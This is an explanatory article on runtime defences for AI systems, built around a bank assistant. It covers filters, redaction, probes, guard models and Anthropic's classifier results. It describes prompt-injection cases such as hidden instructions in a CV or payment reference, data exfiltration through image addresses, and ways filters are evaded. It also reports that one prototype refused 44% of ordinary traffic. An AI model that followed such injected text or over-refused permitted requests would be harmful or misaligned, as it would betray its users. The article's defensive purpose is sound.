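# Runtime security controls for AI systems: filtering, redaction, access control and monitoring

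## What are runtime security controls, and what do they defend against?

Runtime security controls are safeguards that act while a deployed AI system handles requests. They check who is making a request, inspect the model's inputs and outputs, remove sensitive text, limit what the system can access, and record its use. Developers apply other safeguards earlier, while training the model. Runtime controls sit around the finished model, so the operator (the organisation that runs the system for its users) can set most of them even if it didn't build the model.

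*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes predictive AI, which gives an input a label or a score, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A bank may well run both, such as a predictive model that scores card payments for fraud and a customer assistant built on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

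### One request through a bank's assistant

Suppose the assistant has three components besides the model. The first is a system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank gives the model before any customer input. The second is retrieval, software that fetches relevant customer records when a request arrives and adds them to the model's input. The third is a tool that sends email. Because the model chooses when to use the tool, the assistant is an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions.

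A customer asks for an email explaining why the bank charged her £35 last week. Her request passes through seven points where a control can act.

1. **Login.** The bank establishes who she is and which records she may see. It can also cap how many requests one account makes.
2. **Input check.** A filter inspects her message and lets it pass, changes it or blocks it. If she pasted in a full card number by mistake, redaction can remove the number and let the rest through.
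3. **Retrieval.** The system searches for the charge. The search should run with her access rights and no wider ones, since whatever enters the model's input may come out in the answer. The volunteer-written security guide OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends exactly this.
4. **Model.** The system prompt, her message and the records reach the model as one text, and it produces a reply and a request to send an email. The bank's influence at this point is modest: it can word the system prompt carefully, mark which parts of the text are data, and cap the length of the reply.
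5. **Output check.** Another filter inspects the reply before she sees it, for instance for other customers' account numbers or for code that her browser would run.
6. **Tool call.** Before the email leaves, ordinary software outside the model checks whether this session may send one, and to which address.
7. **Log.** The system records the message, the retrieved records, the reply and the tool call. Anomaly detection, which flags use that differs from an established normal, works from these records.

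Practitioners call a rule or check of this kind, outside the model's own training, a guardrail. The order of the points matters because the input check runs before the records arrive, so it covers only what the customer typed. Outsiders write parts of those records, since anyone who sends her money can fill in the payment reference. A bank that filters only the chat box lets this text reach the model unchecked.

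### The threats

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the system, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the bank, an attacker could hide instructions in a payment reference. The user is often the victim in an indirect attack, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and blocking her account would not stop the attacker.

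Disclosure of sensitive data covers any answer or action that reveals information its recipient should not have, such as another customer's records or the system prompt. It can happen by accident. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, crediting the developer Simon Willison, gives three conditions for deliberate theft through an agent: the attacker can get text into the model's input, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The bank's assistant meets all three, through payment references, customer records and email respectively. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft.

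An attacker can also copy a model without breaking in, by sending it many queries and working out its properties from the replies. This is called model extraction. Part of the harm comes later, because the attacker can practice other attacks on the copy, away from the bank's rate limits and monitoring.

Evasion targets predictive models. The attacker alters an input, often very slightly, until the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a fraudster might adjust the size and timing of payments until the fraud model scores them as harmless.

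Resource exhaustion means using up the system's computing capacity, which makes other customers wait or raises the bank's bill. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected prompts of only a few words that start a long task before the model answers.

### Why the checks go around the model

A language model cannot reliably tell the bank's instructions from the text of a payment reference. Older software solved a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is the command, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that no such remedy exists for a language model, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning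 a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is too high.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the problem into a measurement. They gave a model a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and added a stray request, such as one for the name of a group of crows. The request went once into the instructions and once into the text to be judged. If the word "murder" turned up in the answer, the model had carried out the request. The separation score is then

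separation = (requests carried out as instructions but not as data) ÷ (requests carried out as instructions).

Scores range from 0, for a model that treats both positions alike, to 1, for a model that never obeys its data. None of the models reached high separation over 9,160 test items. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. One of the paper's illustrations closely resembles the bank example. An email assistant was told to summarise messages and not to follow any instructions in them. It read a friendly note about a team event that asked for a confirmation, and it sent one even though nobody was attacking it.

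More recent models have the same trouble with harmless text. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents they had to process, for example by translating or polishing them. Each document contained three leftover instructions from ordinary work, such as "Output as JSON" or a note to revise a paragraph. A model passed an item only if it did the task, kept the format and ignored all three leftovers. Within the Qwen3 family of open models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from about 66% for the smallest model to about 38% for the largest. This trend may not hold for other models or settings, since the leading commercial models did better overall, and reasoning helped the large Qwen3 models with a mixture-of-experts design but hurt the smaller conventional ones. Still, no model was fully robust, and extra reinforcement learning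 recovered only part of the loss. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes that models are vulnerable because they judge who is speaking by how a text sounds and largely disregard the label that marks its source.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, as long as instructions and data pass through the same internal representation. Part of their argument concerns an ideal observer who has only that representation and must say whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error is

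error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best observer still errs 5% of the time. For single tokens the overlap is plain, since the word "send" has the same starting representation in a system prompt and in a payment reference. For the deeper layers, where context has been mixed in, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify the same behaviour across endlessly many ways of writing the same content.

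This argument rules out a guarantee, but it does not estimate how often a well-trained model will fail, and the rate may be low. It also does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which actions go ahead. The permission to send email therefore belongs in ordinary code at the tool call, which a payment reference cannot rewrite. If that code allows email only to the address on the customer's file, the restriction holds whatever the model outputs, although the email may still contain false information. Filters that are themselves language models offer less certainty. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these filters too, and that the filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

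### Training, prevention, detection and response

Training is still worthwhile because it reduces successful attacks in every system that uses the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, withstand known attacks, or rank the system prompt above other text. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually has little control over this training. As OWASP AI Exchange points out, it is still responsible for its prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring, which are roughly the control points listed above.

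Some threats arise before any runtime control is in place. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and the main defences are choosing and checking that data carefully. But an attacker can get a similar effect without changing the model by planting false information in the store that the assistant searches. This happens at runtime, so access rules and checks on retrieved text still apply.

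Runtime controls also differ in when they act relative to the harm. The rule on email addresses prevents harm by blocking the message to a stranger before it leaves. An alarm on repeated failed tool calls can detect an attack early, since David C expects an attacker to need several tries to get it right. Responses include suspending the session, withdrawing the email tool or repairing a filter rule. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, adds two further groups of measures, "resolve" and "control". It uses "control" only for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack, whereas security practitioners generally use the word for any safeguard. The draft also states the principle that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible, which is a good reason to include detection and response even where prevention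 looks strong.

### Counting a check's errors

Any check that sorts requests into hostile and harmless will sometimes miss hostile requests and flag harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of hostile requests that the check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are hostile, matters most to the people who answer the alarms. It depends on how common attacks are as well as on these two rates.

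Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile, and the input check flags 95% of the hostile requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The check raises about 5,095 alarms, and 95 of them are real. Precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or just under 1.9%, so the bank's staff would review more than fifty false alarms for each real one. At three minutes per alarm, the review would take about 255 hours. Automatically blocking every flagged request would save that time but turn away about 5,000 legitimate requests.

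A better detection rate hardly helps. Even a check that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only about 2%, because nearly all requests are harmless and the false alarms come from them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in roughly 10,500. The same check is far more precise where attacks are common. If 10,000 of the million requests were hostile, it would catch 9,500 and wrongly flag 4,950, for a precision of about 66%. Precision measured on a vendor's test set in which half the items are attacks will therefore be much higher than precision in use where attacks are rare, even if the vendor's detection and false positive rates are accurate.

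A detection rate of 95% describes single attempts, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of fourteen attempts succeeded would be slightly better than even. Attempts are rarely independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal. But each blocked attempt is logged, and a run of them from one account is much stronger evidence of an attack than any single alarm.

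## How do filters on inputs and outputs work?

What a filter examines largely determines how often it misses attacks or flags harmless requests. The simplest filters compare characters with a list. Others check the form of a message, score its content with a trained model, or measure the internal state of the model they protect. Operators often combine several, using filters that need little compute for the easy items and ones that need more for the rest.

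### Fixed patterns and blocklists

A pattern filter checks whether text matches a given pattern. Someone writes the patterns by hand, or the operator takes them from a list that others maintain. A pattern may be a literal phrase, such as "forget previous instructions", or a rule about format, such as sixteen digits that could be a card number. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide, also suggests looking for things an attacker would need, such as the name of an internal database or a web address where data could be sent.

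Computers compare characters by code number, not appearance, so text needs cleaning before it is compared with a blocklist. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different number, so a forbidden word containing it will not match. A word that mixes alphabets is suspicious in itself. OWASP recommends converting variant encodings of a character to one standard form, deleting invisible characters, removing case differences, and mapping look-alike letters to a common form. On a server set to Turkish, however, ordinary lower-casing turns the "I" of "IGNORE" into a dotless "ı", and the word no longer matches "ignore". Programming languages offer a case-folding function that avoids this problem because it does not depend on the server's language.

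Even on clean text, a pattern catches only the wordings its author foresaw, so paraphrases and translations get through. Patterns also flag innocent text, such as a bank customer's ordinary request to "please ignore my previous instructions about the standing order".

### Format and schema validation

When a message must follow a set format, software called a validator can check it against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type and permitted values of each. The validator returns valid or invalid, usually with the name of the field that failed. For the bank's email tool, the schema might require a recipient, a subject of at most 100 characters and a plain-text body, and allow nothing else. Developers write the schema from the tool's specification and need no training data.

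The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises checking model output against the expected format before another program receives it. OWASP applies the same rule to data that a tool returns to the model.

A message can fit the schema and still be wrong. In one of OWASP's examples, a malicious tool returns valid data that names a different recipient or file. The bank therefore needs its rule that email may go only to the address on record for the customer. The schema also does not constrain the text in the body of the email.

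### Trained classifiers

A filter for free text has to generalise beyond a list of wordings. Developers can train a classifier to do this, using examples that people or other models have labelled. The classifier takes a text and returns a score or a label, often with a category of harm.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how Alibaba's Qwen Team built one such family, in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The team assembled over 1.19 million examples of prompts and answers. Some came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without it to generate them. Larger Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote. The classifier labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe, names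 a category such as violence or personal information, and for answers also reports whether the model refused.

The middle label, "controversial", exists because people disagree about what counts as harmful. The team trained a strict and a permissive version of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. An operator can then choose strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts them as safe. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into a score with a maximum of 100. On a public test set called Aegis, the largest model had an F1 of 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On a test set from OpenAI, it had 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode. The better mode depends on the test set because the people who labelled the two sets followed different rules.

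OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a conventional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from similarities among the labelled examples. It tends to do badly on harms that were rare in its training data, which is why copyright violation was Qwen3Guard's weak category. Changing the policy means collecting new labels and training again. A general-purpose guard model will also lack rules that matter to one business. If the bank's assistant must not give personal investment advice, none of Qwen3Guard's categories will catch a reply that does.

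### Language models that apply a written policy

A language model can apply a rule that no classifier has learned, if the operator writes the rule down. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in a 20-billion or 120-billion-parameter size, takes a policy and a text and returns a decision with its reasoning. The bank could write a policy that allows explaining what an index fund is but forbids advising a customer to buy one. It could revise the policy the same afternoon without retraining the model.

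OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety organisation ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. It warns against words like "generally" and "usually". Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. The operator also chooses the form of the answer: a bare 0 or 1, a rule number, or a rule number with a short justification. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies, including a set for protecting teenagers that it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

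OpenAI reports that, despite this flexibility, gpt-oss-safeguard can perform worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything. Putting several policies in one prompt also slightly reduces its accuracy. *RealGuard* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for reasoning by carrying out the intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of written words. A separate component produces a short explanation when an auditor wants one.

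The judge is itself a language model, so the text it checks can also fool it. The judge's written reasoning helps a reviewer find a badly drafted rule, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision.

### Probes of the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These carry information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running the probe adds little computation.

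Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how to build one. The researchers ran labelled prompts through the model, stored the activations from a layer near the middle, and trained the probe to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In the simplest design,

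score = σ(w · x̄ + b),

where x̄ is the average activation over all tokens, w holds a learned weight for each number in it, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging is a problem for long inputs, because ten suspicious tokens in a document of 10,000 supply only a thousandth of the average. One of the researchers' own designs, MultiMax, therefore uses the highest value that any single token reaches on each of several learned measures.

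*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, a tiny number compared with the model, and updates a running memory of the conversation with each token. The team divided conversations into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and labelled every chunk separately. A probe trained on one label for the whole conversation can't easily learn that a request was harmful but the model's refusal was not. The team wants the probe's score to rise during a harmful request and fall during a refusal, so that the refusal can reach the user. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in testing, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

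Probes are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and even their improved designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and it needs access to those activations, so a bank that uses a model through a supplier's interface would usually depend on the supplier to run the probe.

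### From a score to a decision

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose the bank runs a classifier on 10,000 harmless messages and 100 known attacks, and tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 300 | 97 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 60 |

Raising the threshold wrongly blocks fewer customers but misses more attacks. Reducing both errors at once would take a better classifier.

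A score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of an attack. Scores depend partly on the training data. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples, its classifier began to label as safe some borderline items it had previously labelled unsafe. An operator should therefore set the threshold using its own traffic, and set it again whenever the classifier changes. One way, which Alfano and colleagues used to calibrate their probe, is to fix the tolerable share of false alarms and accept the resulting detection rate. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

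The threshold can vary between requests. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a toolkit that accepts a sensitivity setting between 0 and 1 and a list of forbidden categories with each request. The bank could check a message more strictly when the assistant can send email than when it only answers questions about opening hours.

With two thresholds, a filter that uses little compute can send its doubtful cases to a better one. In the bank's example, the system could allow everything scoring up to 0.40, withhold everything above 0.95, and send the rest to a language model with a written policy. That model would receive 295 of the harmless messages and 37 of the attacks, or about 3% of the test items. Practitioners call this arrangement a cascade. Kramár and colleagues obtained their lowest error by sending about 8% of cases to a language model, though with wide error bars. *Constitutional Classifiers++*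 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at Anthropic, where a first-stage flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms, but it must miss few attacks, because the second stage never receives what the first one allows.

The system must finally do something with the item, and it has four main choices:

- **Pass it.** The system can still log a doubtful item for later review.
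- **Rewrite it.** The system might remove a card number from a customer's message or a suspicious link from a reply. This keeps the conversation going, but it can change the meaning.
- **Withhold it.** The system blocks the message, the reply or the tool call. OWASP recommends telling users when this happens, since they may not know the policy, unless the input is clearly malicious.
- **Ask a person.** The assistant might show the customer a finished email and its recipient and wait for her approval. This suits actions that are hard to undo. OWASP warns that people soon approve without looking if nearly everything they review is harmless, so the bank should save it for a few important actions.

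The right action depends on how certain the filter is and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a filter can remove a suspicious link from a reply and send the rest, but it should hold a suspicious payment.

Sometimes a filter returns nothing because it has crashed or taken too long. The operator has to decide in advance whether the item then passes ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed"). *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, with this choice as an explicit setting. Failing open keeps the service running but leaves it unprotected, and an attacker could exploit that by overloading the filter. The bank could reasonably fail open on general questions and fail closed on anything that sends email.

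### Checking answers while the model writes them

Chat assistants usually display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. If the bank checks only complete answers, it must either hold each one back until the end, which makes customers wait, or risk discovering a harmful answer after the customer has read it. *PGuard* (2026) gives this as a reason to build the filter onto the model's internal computations, so that it can check the text as the model produces it.

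Checking an answer as it is generated is harder than checking a prompt. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that an input filter has the full text, whereas a filter on a streamed answer must decide after seeing only the beginning. An answer that starts "You can avoid this fee by" might continue with "keeping £500 in the account" or with advice to lie on a form.

A filter can check a model's output after every token, after every sentence or once the output is complete. *SentGuard* (2026) argues for checking sentences, because fragments carry too little meaning and checking every token therefore leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its filter runs alongside the model and releases each sentence only after checking it, so the customer sees the text slightly after the model generates it. The Qwen Team, however, reports only a modest loss of performance from checking each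 token. Both groups are describing their own products, and the best choice probably depends on the task. Alfano and colleagues' probe also scores every token, but it keeps a memory of the conversation, so it never scores a fragment in isolation.

Training a token-level filter requires knowing where an answer becomes harmful. To find this point, the Qwen Team cut each unsafe answer after successive tokens and had several models write continuations. The team marked a token as the boundary if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model judged the text so far to be already unsafe. The second test was necessary because some models will continue even a harmless beginning in a harmful way. *Predict, Don't React* presents StreamGuard, a filter that forecasts whether the rest of an answer is likely to be harmful. It doesn't need an exact boundary and can intervene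 before the harmful part appears.

Cunningham and colleagues average a probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token does not block an answer. They also judge the answer together with the prompt, because an answer that uses agreed code words may look harmless by itself.

Even exact patterns can fail on streamed text. Suppose the bank's filter looks for eight-digit account numbers, and the answer arrives in pieces, one ending with "4471" and the next beginning with "9023". Neither piece contains an eight-digit number, so a filter that checks each piece separately passes both. If the filter adds the end of the last piece to the next one before checking, it finds the number, but the customer already has the first half. The log may even record a successful detection. OWASP advises holding text back until it can no longer be part of a match. It also suggests testing the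 filter by splitting the same text in every possible way and confirming that the output is always identical to the output from filtering the whole text at once.

The remaining choice is whether the model should wait for the filter, and Khatri's library supports both options. An inline probe can stop the request before the next token but may slow it down. An asynchronous probe runs separately and adds no delay, but some of the answer may have gone out before the probe finishes. The choice is easier for tool calls, because nobody is reading them as they appear. The bank can hold a complete call to the email tool until every check has finished.

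### Marking untrusted text

Input segregation leaves untrusted text in place and marks it as data, whereas filters remove or block suspicious text. The bank might put each payment reference between two markers and use the system prompt to tell the model to treat anything between them as information, never as an instruction. The sample prompt in OWASP's entry on the subject also uses markers. It contains the task, then an instruction not to carry out instructions found in the input, and then the untrusted text inside the markers.

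The markers must be hard to imitate. If they never change, an attacker who learns them can write a closing marker into a payment reference, and the words after it will appear to come from the bank. The bank can generate a random marker for each request, or pass the text as a field in a structured format such as JSON, which has rules for escaping quotation marks inside a value. OWASP also recommends neutralising anything in the untrusted text that resembles a marker, a role label or a tool call. Every component that assembles prompts has to follow the same scheme, including any that pass on output from tools or other agents.

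Marking untrusted text adds almost no overhead and makes the model less likely to follow instructions planted in it. It can't rule this out, because the model still processes the marked text together with everything else. OWASP calls marking a partial mitigation. If Ye and colleagues are right about role confusion, an instruction written in the style of a system prompt can still work inside markers. Marking also doesn't stop an attacker who types directly into the chat, where the assistant is supposed to follow the user's requests.

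It also helps to inspect the text before it enters the prompt. OWASP recommends doing this as early as possible, for example when the system fetches a record. This covers text that a filter on the chat box doesn't check, and the bank can apply strict rules to payment references without tightening the rules for customers' own messages.

### Output handling

A model's reply often goes to another program, such as a browser or a database, which may treat part of it as a command. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the organisation's list of leading risks for language model applications, advises developers to check the model's output as they would check any user's input. A newer edition of the list, OWASP (2026), was published in August, and the OWASP AI Exchange now cites the risk as entry 10. The defences are deterministic, meaning they apply a fixed rule and give the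 same result every time, and they don't need to recognise an attack.

For example, a customer asks the bank's assistant a harmless question about a payment from Aoife O'Brien. The payment reference reads `Dinner <b>thanks!</b>` because Aoife copied it from a web page.

The assistant first looks up the payment in a database. If the software pasted the name into a database command, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" would end the name early and the command would fail. In a parameterised query, the bank's developers fix the command in advance, so the apostrophe is just part of the name.

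This protection depends on a person writing the command. A model that writes entire database commands can produce a destructive one without any injection. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks the chat assistant to delete all the tables. The bank can avoid this by giving the model a small set of fixed queries and letting it supply only the values.

The reply then goes to the customer's browser. On a web page, `<b>` is an instruction to print the following words in bold. Output encoding replaces the angle brackets with codes for the characters themselves, so `<b>` becomes `&lt;b&gt;` and the customer sees the reference exactly as Aoife entered it. Without encoding, the browser would harmlessly print "thanks!" in bold, but it might also run a script if a reference contained one.

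The right treatment depends on where the text is going. Encoding text for a web page does not make it safe for a database, and preparing it for either one does not make it safe for a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against passing model output to a shell at all. None of these measures checks whether the reply is true, so if the assistant reports the wrong amount for Aoife's payment, the browser will still display that amount.

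Links and images need their own limits because they can carry data out. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request includes the image's full address. The OWASP AI Exchange describes how a manipulated model can put sensitive data into that address, which sends the data to whoever runs the server without the customer clicking anything. A link does the same if she clicks it. The bank can allow images only from its own servers and turn any link outside an approved list into plain text. It can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists where a page may load images and scripts from. The browser then blocks images from anywhere else, even if the bank's own check missed them. The policy does not stop a customer from following a link, so the bank still needs the approved list.

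## How well do filters work, and what do they cost?

A filter's detection rate is only useful alongside three other figures: the share of ordinary requests it blocks, the extra computing it requires, and the effort attackers spent trying to get past it. Developers seldom publish all of these figures, but Anthropic has done so for its Constitutional Classifiers, the best-documented filters in commercial use. The classifiers are meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

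### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a subject, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) based the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* on a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it listed acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. The team used a version of Claude without safety training to write questions and answers for the categories. They translated and paraphrased these, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. To limit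 false alarms, they added harmless questions collected from contractors. They used this data to train two language models, one to check the prompt and one to score the answer after every token.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted covered all ten questions, although nine covered more than six. One report seemed at first to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

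The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for normal use. The team then built an updated version from smaller models. It had a longer list of harmless content and looked only for chemical weapons. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement reports that, of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model took 23.7% more compute with the classifiers.

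Refusals and false positives depend heavily on the subject. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals among people asking about chemistry. When they applied the updated method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. They also found that in 1.17% of attempts, the filter cut off a streamed answer only after harmful information had already gone out.

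In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers benefited from an automatic grader, which showed at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and from classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

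The developer Simon Willison objected to the goal that Anthropic had set. In his view, a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have a partial answer to this, a simple model of a project whose steps must all succeed. They assume that an attacker with full information completes each step 95% of the time. Against the classifiers, they give the attacker full information on 60% of steps and partial information, with a 50% chance of success, on the other 40%. The chance per step is then

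0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over ten steps, the attacker's chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, so the real reduction may be smaller. The reduction over many steps also doesn't help when a single answer is enough to do the damage, as when the bank's assistant reveals one customer's account details.

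### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues describe the later system, in which a probe checks every conversation and a trained classifier judges the suspicious ones. They tested it and three earlier designs by having paid attackers try to get answers to eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

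| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

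The clearest result is the drop in computing overhead. The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than before, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point rise from 2025, which came from a small sample. The first design in the table, Anthropic's own rebuild of the older system, had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The new rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

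The measured gain in security also rests on few events. If the final system were only as strong as the first design, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two external classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools.

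The bank should not expect similar figures from a filter against prompt injection. Anthropic's classifiers screen for a narrow subject that few customers ever raise. A payment reference telling the assistant to email a statement to a new address would use ordinary banking words, with no unusual subject for the filter to detect.

### Comparing guard models

Operators who can't build their own filters often choose among guard models, which are ready-made classifiers that other organisations publish. Developers usually rank these by the combined F1 score, which can hide large differences in false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, compares the chip developers' own guard models with four public ones, in English and five other languages. It reports that the developers' larger model came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on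 every overall measure, but flagged 9.8% of harmless items, less than half that Qwen3Guard version's rate. The rate ranged from 17.8% to 29.2% across gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

The developers have an interest in this result, but the false alarm rates are high enough to matter even if the ranking is wrong. Test sets often contain harmless items that look suspicious, so the false alarm rate on a bank's ordinary messages should be much lower. The F1 scores are also somewhat inflated, because the developers used whichever of the strict and loose settings scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose a setting without knowing which will score better.

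False alarms do more harm when a filter guards an agent, because one wrongly blocked step can end a whole task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, raised false alarms on 2.68% of harmless tasks when it checked the agent's input and on 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. The agent completed 61.87% of the harmless tasks without a filter, 59.20% with Llama Guard checking its input, and 45.15% with another filter, EMBGuard, checking its plans. Showing EMBGuard the agent's camera image as well reduced its false alarms from 26.76% to 18.12%, but the image diluted the warning signs and let more attacks through.

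Delay varied even more in that benchmark. RoboSafe made harmless tasks take 20.4 times as long, and RoboGuard about 15 times. Llama Guard reduced the time slightly in one setting, probably because a task ends early when the filter blocks it. Text filters can be very fast. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports average delays of about 22 to 85 milliseconds for three types of filter. A bank customer wouldn't notice one 85-millisecond check, but fifty in a row would delay an agent by more than four seconds.

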